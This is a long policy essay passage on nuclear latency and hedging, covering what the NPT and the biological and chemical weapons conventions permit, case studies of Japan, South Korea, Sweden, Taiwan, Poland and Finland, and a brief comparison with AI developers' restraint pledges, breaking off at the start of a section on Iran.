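# Weapons Capability Kept Under a Promise Not to Use It: States and AI Developers

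## Renouncing a weapon while keeping the means to build it

Nearly every state has promised never to acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but many of them have the laboratories, materials and trained people they would need to break that promise. A public promise of this kind, made by treaty, law or statement, is called a renunciation. The remaining ability to build the weapon is called latency. Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the nuclear field, because electricity and bomb programmes share much of their machinery, but the same questions arise for biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, for AI models.

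Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described such a capacity in a television interview on 12 February 2024. He compared a nuclear weapon to a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, and that each had its own purpose. He did not say Iran had made every part, but he did say it had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Levite and Dalton (2026) interpret him as saying that Iran was deliberately accumulating what it would need if its leaders decided to build a bomb. Iranian officials have long maintained that international law permits all of this. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the treaties forbid.

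Some renunciations are easier to take back than others. Japan's three non-nuclear principles are government policy, and the government is now reviewing them. Finland's nuclear energy law categorically banned nuclear weapons until parliament removed the ban in June 2026. A promise made by treaty is harder to take back because other governments are party to it, so most of the argument about lawful latency is about treaty texts.

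### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Writers on nuclear weapons often use "latency" and "hedging" interchangeably. Levite and Dalton try to distinguish them by placing every stage on one scale, from general technical competence to a warhead on a missile. On this scale, fissile material means the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, and weaponisation means turning that material into a working explosive device.

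| Stage | What the state has | Rough time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity with no orientation to weapons | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate and reversible option | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme for fissile material, basic weaponisation and delivery options | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components for a crude first weapon, and improvised delivery | Weeks |
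| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Fissile cores and explosive packages, still apart from each other and from any missile or aircraft | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Complete warheads on their delivery vehicles | None |

A threshold state, on this account, would need only about three to six months to produce a first nuclear device once its leaders decided to build one. Levite and Dalton also require that the state intend to reach this position and, at least for the time being, to stop there. It must have a programme to acquire the capabilities, a plan for converting them quickly into weapons, and some idea of how it will use them politically. Hedging is the broader strategy of creating the option to build a weapon while holding back from building it, and the threshold is its most advanced form.

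The scale is less clear near the top. A state that has produced fissile cores and weapon components has "arguably" passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled or tested a weapon. India and Pakistan were in that position during the 1990s, "a screwdriver turn away" from a weapon. The timings are rough, as Levite and Dalton acknowledge. The chart gives weeks for the screwdriver stage, while the essay's text gives hours or days.

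A harder problem with a single line is that it assumes capability and intent rise together. Japan has had many of the technical means for a bomb since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. They also find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option. Judged by how quickly it could build a weapon, Japan belongs at or near the threshold, but judged by intent it belongs at the bottom, with "latency", which they reserve for capacity that builds up unintentionally through peaceful or other military work.

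Others use "latency" for capacity of any kind. South Korean politicians who call for "nuclear latency" want Seoul to acquire the ability to make nuclear weapons. Tristan Volpe's book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) is about weak states that deliberately use nuclear technology to compel strong ones. The wider sense is also more practical, because outsiders can often observe a capacity but usually have to guess its purpose. From here on, therefore, latency means the capacity, whatever the holder intends. Hedging means deliberately building or keeping that capacity as an option. A threshold state is any state within roughly three to six months of a first device.

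Analysts have often misjudged why states develop nuclear capabilities. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002–03), Levite asked why the 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had not come true. Many governments had reversed course, restrained themselves or hedged, which he credited mainly to a political climate the United States had created. He warned that some might yet resume. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), he went further and faulted the forecasters. He argued that intelligence estimates, and much of the scholarship that relied on them, had attributed a desire for the bomb to states that had little or none, because analysts did not seriously consider other motives for activity that looked like a weapons programme. If he is right, a number of the states that histories list as failed proliferators never set out to acquire the weapon.

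### The five attributes

Fissile material is the first of five attributes that Levite and Dalton look for in a threshold state. It does not occur in nature in a form usable in a bomb. A state gets it by enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, or by reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both processes are also used to make fuel for civil reactors, so they are called dual-use, meaning that they have both civil and weapons purposes.

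The second attribute is weaponisation, which requires specialised people, facilities and know-how. The third is a delivery vehicle to carry the warhead to its target. The fourth, which Levite and Dalton call militarisation, consists of the military units that would guard, move and maintain the weapon and fire it on command, along with their doctrine and training. The fifth is policy. A government at the threshold has to keep the option ready without exercising it, get some political benefit from it, and cope with the reaction at home and abroad.

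A state can advance on all five at different rates, so two threshold states can differ considerably. One with a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium but little warhead work might build a crude device in a few months but need much longer to build a warhead that a missile could carry. Another might have the missiles and most of the warhead engineering and lack only the fissile material.

Politicians tend to judge threshold status by only one of these five attributes. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in May 2025 that a country enriching uranium to 60 percent uranium-235 is in essence a threshold state. They focus on fissile material because it is the bottleneck in building a weapon, is comparatively easy to observe, and can be weighed. It is also the only one of the five that an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has a standing mandate to check.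 The IAEA's routine remit does not extend to warhead design, missiles or military planning.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member undertakes in Article II "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article III requires these other members to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material through accounting and inspection. Article IV preserves the right of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they comply with the rest of the treaty.

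The treaty does not define "manufacture". The word could cover everything from the first design study onward, or only final assembly, and a state can develop much of the capability to build a weapon between those two points. The negotiators knew this. They debated the word at length and eventually settled on a test of purpose, according to Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog. The test is named after William Foster, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who explained it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 10 July 1968. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints his statement.

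Foster told the senators that when other delegations asked what "manufacture" meant, American negotiators had declined to give a comprehensive definition because nobody could foresee every situation. They had offered some observations instead. The main one was that if the facts indicated a state was doing something in order to acquire a nuclear explosive device, that "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would therefore be manufacture, as would producing components that could only be relevant to such a device.

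He also gave examples of activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves. These included enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material, provided that the work belonged to a peaceful programme and was under IAEA safeguards. The same applied to plutonium-fuelled power reactors, fast breeder reactors and research on the properties of metallic plutonium. Levite and Dalton, however, count converting uranium or plutonium into metal, casting the metal and enriching uranium beyond 20 percent among the activities that now have few legitimate peaceful uses. Yet they find no legal prohibition of any of these, and no international consensus for one.

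Foster's answer was one government's reading and does not appear in the treaty text. Still, the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat judged that the criteria have gone unchallenged, Arms Control Wonk reports. American officials were still relying on them in 2005. They wrote in a compliance report that year that the prohibition on manufacture "reaches more than simply the final assembly" of a weapon and that the purpose of an activity is an important factor, as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*.

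Foster's reading of the NPT partly conflicts with that of Levite and Dalton, who write that the treaty does not ban the accumulation of materials, components or other elements that would let a state acquire weapons rapidly. They agree with Foster about materials but not about components, at least those with no use outside a weapon, because Foster counted producing these as manufacture. On Foster's reading, a state can lawfully enrich uranium, stockpile materials, build missiles and train physicists, but it cannot make parts that belong only in a bomb. That limit is roughly where the threshold ends on Levite and Dalton's own scale.

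A government that builds an enrichment plant in order to have a bomb plainly has the forbidden purpose. The case is less clear for a hedging government, which builds the plant so that it could make a bomb if its neighbourhood became dangerous, because Foster's wording concerns the acquisition of a device. A strict lawyer could still argue that a threshold programme with a standing plan for rapid conversion to weapons fails the test, but proving it would require the plan itself, which governments do not hand over. Foster also said that placing an activity under IAEA safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not by itself settle whether the activity complied with the treaty. The presence of inspectors is therefore not enough to support Iran's claim to legality.

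Article X of the treaty also lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, provided it gives three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. According to Levite and Dalton, governments wanted this assurance, along with the practical ability to turn legitimately acquired nuclear assets to weapons use after withdrawing. A threshold state that waited out the notice period before starting to build a weapon could have its first device six to nine months after announcing its withdrawal, without breaking the treaty, and a less scrupulous state would start sooner.

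The other nuclear treaties do not close this gap either. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright but, as Levite and Dalton read it, does not restrict threshold capability. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, even allows explosions of nuclear devices for peaceful purposes, including devices similar to those in weapons.

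### Purpose in the biological and chemical conventions

Purpose became part of the nuclear rules through interpretation, but it is written into the text of the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory may therefore hold an organism suitable for a weapon, in an amount that suits vaccine work. "Protective" also covers defence, so an army may study an agent to protect its soldiers from it, and will learn things that would be useful to an attacker. The article separately bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, but it does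 not list research among the forbidden acts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classifies toxic chemicals by their intended purpose. They and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine has killed soldiers, but the drafters could not ban it outright because it is also used to purify drinking water. A closed list of forbidden chemicals would have gone out of date as new ones were invented.

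This kind of drafting is stricter than the NPT about quantity. A stock of a toxic chemical far beyond any civil need is evidence of a violation even before anyone has filled a shell, whereas Foster's answer set no limit on fissile material in a peaceful programme under IAEA safeguards. Levite and Dalton would like a similar nuclear rule requiring states with significant fissile material activities to demonstrate a clear commercial need for them.

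The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention also let states keep the means to make the weapons they ban. A state may lawfully keep vaccine fermenters, pesticide plants and the people who know how to run them, and whether it is complying depends on what it intends to do with them. A state may also withdraw, with three months' notice under the biological convention and ninety days' under the chemical one.

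### The price of adherence

If Levite and Dalton are right about the history, a stricter nuclear treaty was not achievable. In their account, governments interested in nuclear weapons would renounce them only if they could reverse that decision in an emergency, and would open their nuclear material to inspection only if they could still produce and stockpile it. The course of the negotiations is consistent with this. *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009) recounts that an eighteen-nation committee worked on the treaty from the end of July 1965 to April 1968, and that the draft the United States and the Soviet Union then took to the United Nations still needed several amendments to satisfy non-nuclear states. Italy gave the treaty qualified support, but it continued its own fuel-cycle programmes, delayed ratification and tried for several years to preserve the option of producing weapons.

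India stayed out of the treaty altogether. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi opposed it because, with China and Pakistan nearby, she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of producing nuclear weapons. Brazil objected that the treaty would stop it from developing peaceful nuclear explosives. These refusals confirm how highly governments valued the option, but they also show that some governments thought the treaty took it away. Part of the explanation may be that India and Brazil wanted to be free to carry out nuclear explosions, which the NPT does forbid. India carried out an explosion in 1974 that it described as peaceful.

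Before the treaty, forecasters expected some 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1990s, according to *background papers on nuclear verification issues* from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. Levite and Dalton count nine states with nuclear weapons today, four that gave them up and twenty-one that explored the idea without ending up with the weapon. They conclude that the bargain generally worked. It is less clear how much of that result came from letting states keep the means to build a weapon. Levite's earlier article attributes most of it to American policy, and the later essay emphasizes security guarantees, such as those that NATO members and Japan received. Nobody can say how many states would have signed a stricter treaty, since none was offered.

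Critics reply that the gap shelters the very states the treaty should restrain. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) credits the NPT with helping to prevent the spread of weapons, but criticises it for recognising an "inalienable" right to peaceful nuclear energy, leaving that right largely undefined where the production of nuclear explosive fuels was concerned, and making withdrawal relatively easy. Levite and Dalton concede much of this. The grey area gives cover to a government that wants to reach the threshold and stay there, and it can make leaders less afraid to try. They can put off the final decision, deny that they are heading for a weapon, and back down later without embarrassment. Taiwanese officials said explicitly in the 1970s and 1980s that they wanted a threshold capability.

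The objection has grown stronger because the bargain rested on three assumptions that have weakened. The first was that weapons-grade material would be hard to produce and harder to hide, but centrifuges have since made enrichment cheaper, easier and much simpler to conceal. The second was that states without nuclear weapons would not stockpile such material under a pretence of civil use. Iran accumulated enough near-weapons-grade uranium for several bombs, with no plausible civil purpose for it. The third was that only the established nuclear powers would put highly enriched fuel to military uses other than weapons, which a state may do outside IAEA safeguards. Brazil's navy now runs an enrichment plant that is to fuel a submarine. In 1968 the concession seemed to carry little risk, and for some decades that was probably true. It is more dangerous now, and the states that benefit from it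 have no reason to give it up.

Closing the gap would need wide agreement on where a peaceful programme ends. Levite and Dalton suggest that an NPT review conference, the periodic meeting of the treaty's members, could record such an agreement in its final document, for instance by phasing out the conversion of fissile material into metal except for special purposes. Agreement is unlikely, however. The conference in the spring of 2026 ended without consensus, as the previous two had. The ostensible cause was language about Iran, but *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) points to a deeper and much older disagreement over when and why states should give up their nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton find it inconceivable that non-nuclear states would accept new restrictions while that disagreement lasts, so Foster's purpose test, now 58 years old, remains the working rule.

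### Promises about an AI model

What an AI developer keeps when it promises restraint depends on what the promise covers. If it promises to limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), it still has the chips and staff to exceed the limit. If it promises never to release the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it still holds them and can run or retrain the model itself. If it promises to maintain model safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and access rules that stop users from reaching a capability, the model still has that capability, and the developer can loosen the safeguards whenever it likes. Only the first case looks much like nuclear latency, where the weapon is still unbuilt and building it takes time. In the other two, the developer has already built the dangerous model, and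 the promise is about who gets to use it.

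## Keeping the option open inside a civil nuclear programme

A state can openly acquire the means to build a nuclear weapon. It can own enrichment and reprocessing plants, declare their contents to the IAEA, and explain them as energy policy, and that explanation may be entirely true. The plants work the same way whatever the government intends, so a programme can be a deliberate hedge, an energy policy that yields the ability to build a weapon as a by-product, or a mixture of the two. Japan has the longest and best-documented record of this, and most of the dispute is about how to interpret that record.

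### How a declared programme preserves the option

A power reactor alone does little to give a state a weapons option. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, which a state can buy abroad, and nobody can use the plutonium in spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. The option comes from enrichment and reprocessing plants. An enrichment plant gives a state the machines, suppliers and trained staff it would need to enrich uranium further. A reprocessing plant gives it separated plutonium, which the operator is supposed to blend with uranium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn.

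If reprocessing separates plutonium faster than the reactors burn it, a stock builds up. Breakout time is the time between deciding to build a bomb and having enough weapons-usable material for one. It depends more on the stock than on the reprocessing plant, and it is short for a state that already has tonnes in store. Inspectors count the stock and would probably notice if the government seized it, but by then the government would have the material.

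A nuclear submarine programme can also keep the option open. American and British naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so a government that wants nuclear submarines can have a military reason, unconnected with bombs, to enrich well beyond what power stations need. Routine IAEA safeguards need not cover the fuel while the navy is using it. How much latency the state gains depends on who makes the fuel. Australia gains very little, because it is to receive sealed reactors from its American and British partners and has agreed not to enrich or reprocess. Brazil's navy has its own enrichment plant and staff, which it will keep even if the submarine is never finished.

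Space launchers and research preserve other parts of the capability. A solid-fuel rocket can be kept ready to launch for long periods, as a military missile must be, and engineers who build one for satellites learn much of what a missile designer knows. Defence laboratories can study what a nuclear explosion would do to their own troops, which teaches them something about how a weapon behaves. A civil programme therefore covers fissile material very well, delivery partly, and warhead design hardly at all.

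### Japan's plutonium

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Most of it was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese spent fuel under contract. The figure for 2011 comes from *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013), which treats Japan as a deliberate hedger.

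| End of year | In Japan (tonnes) | Abroad (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.3 | 35.0 | 44.3 |
| 2024 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 44.4 |
| 2025 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 44.4 |

The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, its accounting unit for one first-generation weapon. By that measure, Japan holds enough plutonium on its territory for about 1,240 weapons. Experts disagree about how useful it would be, because it came from power reactors and weapons designers prefer a different grade. Samuels and Schoff think using it would take Japan extra time and effort, and that highly enriched uranium from the enrichment plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, would be the likelier route. They also cite the US Department of Energy's view that reactor-grade plutonium could make reliable weapons.

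The size of the stock is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Japan has long had enough plutonium for a few dozen bombs, and each further tonne adds almost nothing to the weapons option. Samuels and Schoff say the stock far exceeds the needs of any plausible power or weapons programme. It looks more like the leftovers of a failed energy plan. Japan meant to burn plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which produce more of it than they consume, but the breeders never worked commercially, and in 2016 the government decided to scrap the main one, Monju. Japan planned instead to burn the plutonium in ordinary reactors as MOX fuel, but most of those reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

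In 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced a policy of reducing the country's stock of separated plutonium. Seven years later the total was almost the same as in 2011. During 2025 no reactor in Japan began burning any of it, and no plant separated more. The amount inside the country rose only because a French plant turned 1.3 tonnes of the plutonium into MOX fuel and shipped it to the Takahama power station.

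Rokkasho is also the site of the reprocessing plant on which the whole system was supposed to depend. Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan* reports that its builders first promised to finish it in 1997 and have postponed completion 27 times. The government has not given up on the plant. Nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that the government plans to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as fourteen by the 2050s, although its fuel-cycle policy has no clear way forward.

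The official reason to continue is that reprocessing saves uranium and reduces the amount and toxicity of high-level waste, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*. A more practical reason is the shortage of storage for spent fuel. Three power stations will run out of room in their cooling pools within five years, according to industry figures reported by Yamaguchi (2026) in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. Aomori, the prefecture around Rokkasho, accepted spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the project is abandoned, Aomori can demand that the operator take the fuel away, which would send it back to power stations that have nowhere to put it. This problem alone could keep the project going, whether or not anyone in the government wants to keep a weapons option.

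### What Japanese officials wrote about the option

The case that Japan deliberately kept the option open rests mainly on documents from 1957 to 1971. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had the government's legal office declare that the constitution allowed Japan to possess nuclear weapons for self-defence, a position later governments kept. Two years later the foreign ministry warned that declaring Japan would not go nuclear could limit its flexibility on security, according to newly released papers reported in The Japan Times' *No nuke policy ruled out years before declaration* (2008).

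China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made the question of a Japanese bomb urgent. The Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence body attached to the prime minister's office, commissioned a study from four university academics, who worked on it from 1968 to 1970. They concluded that Japan could build a small number of bombs without much technical difficulty but that doing so would be politically unwise. Building them would have been less practical than this suggests, because the plutonium was to come from a reactor bought from Britain. To use it, Japan would have had to repudiate the inspection terms of the British agreement, which the academics thought damaging and unlikely.

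A 1969 foreign ministry paper went further, saying that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the NPT. The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun disclosed the paper in 1994. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed*, the newspaper described it as a top-secret, 100-page guideline by senior officials, who wanted to preserve the potential whatever pressure foreign governments applied. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima* paraphrases the paper as renouncing possession of nuclear weapons only "for the present".

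Ministry officials also raised the subject with West German counterparts in February 1969. Meeting them at the resort of Hakone, they hinted that Japan might acquire nuclear arms and asked for support. This account comes from West German papers, and Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010) describes a Japanese ministry report that effectively confirmed it. In September the foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, told the Soviet premier that Japan was capable of arming itself with nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to, according to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in 69* (2007).

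In 1971 Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, gave the clearest statement of why Japan should keep the option open. Kubo thought nuclear weapons would do Japan little good, because the country was too small and densely populated to survive a nuclear exchange and nobody would believe a threat to start one. He still wanted Japan to be able to develop "considerable nuclear armament capability at any time", because he thought the United States would then worry about proliferation and keep its alliance with Japan.

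These papers are good evidence that some officials wanted the option, but weaker evidence that their wish shaped the nuclear industry. None of them is an order for a plant or a decision to fund one. A government in a hurry for plutonium would have pushed ahead with its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai-mura, but that project fell behind schedule in the 1960s.

### The three non-nuclear principles

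In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced three principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. He had earlier spoken in favour of a Japanese bomb, and Samuels and Schoff report that he privately called the principles "nonsense". He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974. A companion policy, announced a year after the principles, committed Japan to civil nuclear power, disarmament and reliance on American nuclear weapons.

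Japan's third non-nuclear principle is not to allow nuclear weapons into the country, but for decades the government ignored the possibility that visiting American ships and aircraft were carrying them. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that if Japan's security depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and justify the decision to the public.

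Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long wanted to change this third principle. In a 2024 book, she wrote that Japan should keep the bans on possession and production, but that the ban on entry could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis. The Saudi newspaper Okaz summarises the passage in *81 Years After the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Disaster, Japan Faces a New Nuclear Dilemma*. Qazinform's *Japan may consider review of 3 nonnuclear principles* reports that by November 2025 an opposition leader was urging her in parliament to drop the idea.

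The review is part of a rewrite of Japan's three main security documents, due by the end of 2026. Takaichi told parliament on 14 October that her government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua citing the newspaper Nikkei. By 10 November, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), the government was leaning towards keeping all three principles and adding an exception, based on Okada's answer, that would let nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency, but the final decision would wait for coalition talks and an expert panel.

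The review concerns American weapons. Nothing in it would let Japan make or own a bomb, and an exception for emergencies would tie Japan more closely to the American arsenal. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) notes that the same coalition talks are also expected to cover whether Japan should acquire nuclear-powered submarines. That question is more relevant to latency, because a submarine programme with Japanese-made fuel would give the enrichment plant a military customer for the first time.

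### Which reading fits Japan

Statements by Japanese politicians, as well as old papers, support Samuels and Schoff's argument. Satoshi Morimoto, defence minister in 2012, defended nuclear power after Fukushima as the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, wanted to keep commercial reactors because they would let Japan produce a warhead quickly. Japan has also built solid-fuel rockets since 1956. When the space agency dropped its large M-V rocket in 2006 to save money, some members of parliament objected because they wanted to keep the technology for possible military use.

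But Japan lacks much of what it would need to turn a stock of plutonium into an arsenal. Samuels and Schoff list warhead design, reliable delivery vehicles, a command system and a safe test site among the gaps. Japanese scientists are strong in several relevant branches of physics, but they work in scattered civil laboratories and have little contact with defence planners. Japan's rockets were not designed to re-enter the atmosphere or hit a target. Estimates of how long Japan would need range from under six months to ten years, partly because some are for a single bomb and others are for a force that could survive an attack. A secret government study in 2006 estimated that Japan would need three to five years just to reach trial production of a small warhead.

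*Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, uses Japan as its main example of a state that could build nuclear weapons but does not intend to. In its latest conclusion, presented in June 2026, the IAEA found that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities. This rules out any diversion the inspectors could detect, but a government can keep the option of building weapons without diverting any material.

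Both readings are partly right. Energy and waste explain why the plants exist and why nobody can close them, and Japan would probably have the same plants even if it had never thought about weapons. The security officials saw that the energy programme was already creating a weapons option and decided to protect it. This is a mild form of hedging, since there is little sign that Japan has ever funded the missing parts.

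### South Korea

South Korea did start a weapons programme. President Park Chung-hee launched it in secret in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the peninsula. His government then arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The plant would have been a declared civil facility, justified on energy grounds much as Japan's was, but American officials saw it as the route to a bomb. They pressed France and South Korea to drop the deal, and warned that it put reactor financing and the alliance at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

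The next disclosure came in 2004, when South Korea admitted to the IAEA that government scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, without authorisation, and that others had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. Some of the uranium was close to weapons grade, Samuels and Schoff note, but the total was a fraction of a gram, far below the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The government said individual researchers had acted out of curiosity, and the tiny amounts fit that explanation. But the work took place at a state institute and the government had failed to report it, so the IAEA's board expressed serious concern, though it did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

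The current debate is about American consent, which South Korea needs under its civil nuclear agreement with the United States, renewed in 2015, to enrich or reprocess material that the agreement covers. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States approved South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines, promised to work on sources of fuel for them, and backed a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. This political commitment did not amend the 2015 agreement or establish an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

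President Lee Jae-myung's government presents the submarines as conventionally armed and the fuel cycle as an industrial need. The industrial case has merit. South Korea runs about two dozen reactors on fuel that others enrich, its storage pools are filling up, and Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, which has led several countries to consider building their own plants. But Levite and Dalton stress that the politicians in Seoul who call for "nuclear latency" openly want a weapons option. An enrichment plant would satisfy both groups, and its design would not show which had prevailed, though the terms of the arrangement might. South Korea will gain much less of a weapons option if it buys its submarine fuel from the United States and enriches only to power-station levels, in a plant with foreign partners, than if it makes all the fuel itself.

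### Sweden and Taiwan

Sweden kept the option of building nuclear weapons open through research that it called defensive. Its military began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and wanted them by the late 1950s. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government put off the decision and allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack. Defence scientists interpreted this broadly, arguing that they could not protect the country from a bomb without understanding one, and continued work close to weapons design. Ministers, for their part, spoke of preserving Sweden's "freedom of action". The civil programme favoured heavy-water reactors, which ran on natural uranium and so did not need imported enriched fuel. These reactors could also have supplied plutonium for weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and wound down the weapons-related work over the next few years.

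Protection research was useful to a neutral country that expected to be near any nuclear war, and fuel independence was a sensible aim. But the same research would have shortened the path to a bomb, and the politicians who approved it knew that. Calling the work protection research let them put off deciding whether to build one for about a decade.

Taiwan's leaders wanted to stop just short of a weapon. After China's 1964 test, they set up a nuclear research institute with close ties to the military, bought a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, and began small-scale work on reprocessing. All of this had a plausible scientific purpose. In 1976 and 1977 American officials, alarmed partly by what IAEA inspectors had found, made Taiwan give up reprocessing. The work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA, left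 for the United States, and Washington had the reactor shut down. Research alone hardly explains repeated secret work on reprocessing, so it is less convincing to attribute Taiwan's programme to energy or scientific research than Japan's.

### Poland and Finland

Two European governments have attracted attention in 2026 with much less nuclear infrastructure. Levite and Dalton quote Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, as saying that the country should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". This could mean a Polish weapon, the capacity to build one, or a bigger part in an ally's nuclear arrangements. Nawrocki does not run the government, however, and Poland has very little to hedge with because it has no operating power reactor and no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

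Finland went further and changed its law in June, removing its domestic ban on nuclear weapons. The change created no weapons programme, and Finland remains bound by the NPT. It has five power reactors but does not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which it plans to bury. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and the practical effect of the change is to allow allied weapons on its territory, much as Japan's proposed exception would.

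### What an ally's guarantee changes

A state under an ally's nuclear protection can refuse the bomb without feeling defenceless. Japan's renunciation depended on such protection. In 1965 Sato asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for a pledge to use nuclear weapons against China if war came, and McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson gave it. Sato announced the three principles two years later. When protection seems to weaken, a state may start or resume weapons work. Park's programme in South Korea followed the withdrawal of an American division, and Taiwan resumed its work after Washington decided to recognise Beijing in 1979. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls preparing for an ally's desertion "insurance hedging".

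The guarantee also gives the protector power over the option. Washington could stop Park's French plant and shut Taiwan's reactor because both governments needed American protection and nuclear technology. Sweden fits this pattern less well, because it decided against the bomb without belonging to an alliance. Its reasons included cost, political division and better uses for its defence budget. Some historians think it also counted on American help in a war, but it had no treaty that promised any.

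Kubo argued that latency can help an ally keep its security guarantee, as well as substitute for it. This differs from latent deterrence, which tries to discourage an enemy with a weapon not yet built. Japanese leaders have repeatedly used latency to keep the American guarantee. After North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, Taro Aso, then foreign minister, reminded the world that Japan could build nuclear weapons. That month the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, went to Tokyo and reaffirmed the full range of American commitments.

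Such reassurance has become harder to give. In the 1960s the United States kept nearly 3,000 nuclear weapons on land in the Asia-Pacific, about 1,200 of them on Okinawa. It removed the last in 1991 and has since relied on words, consultations and weapons based elsewhere. Levite and Dalton find that the countries now considering moving to the nuclear threshold are mostly American allies who fear that the United States will abandon its commitments. If Levite and Dalton are right, American pressure will also work less well than it did on Park, because a government that already expects to lose the guarantee has less to fear from a threat to withdraw it.

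## How Iran kept the option after halting its weapons programme

Iran has no nuclear-armed ally pledged to defend it, and unlike Japan, it once ran a secret, organised project to design a warhead. Its leaders stopped that project in 2003 but kept the people and records. Over the next two decades, Iran built up its uranium enrichment, the other half of the capability, mostly at declared plants that IAEA inspectors visited.

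### The project that stopped

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has had an IAEA safeguards agreement in force since 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The warhead project, called the Amad Plan, was still secret. The physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh directed it under the defence ministry.

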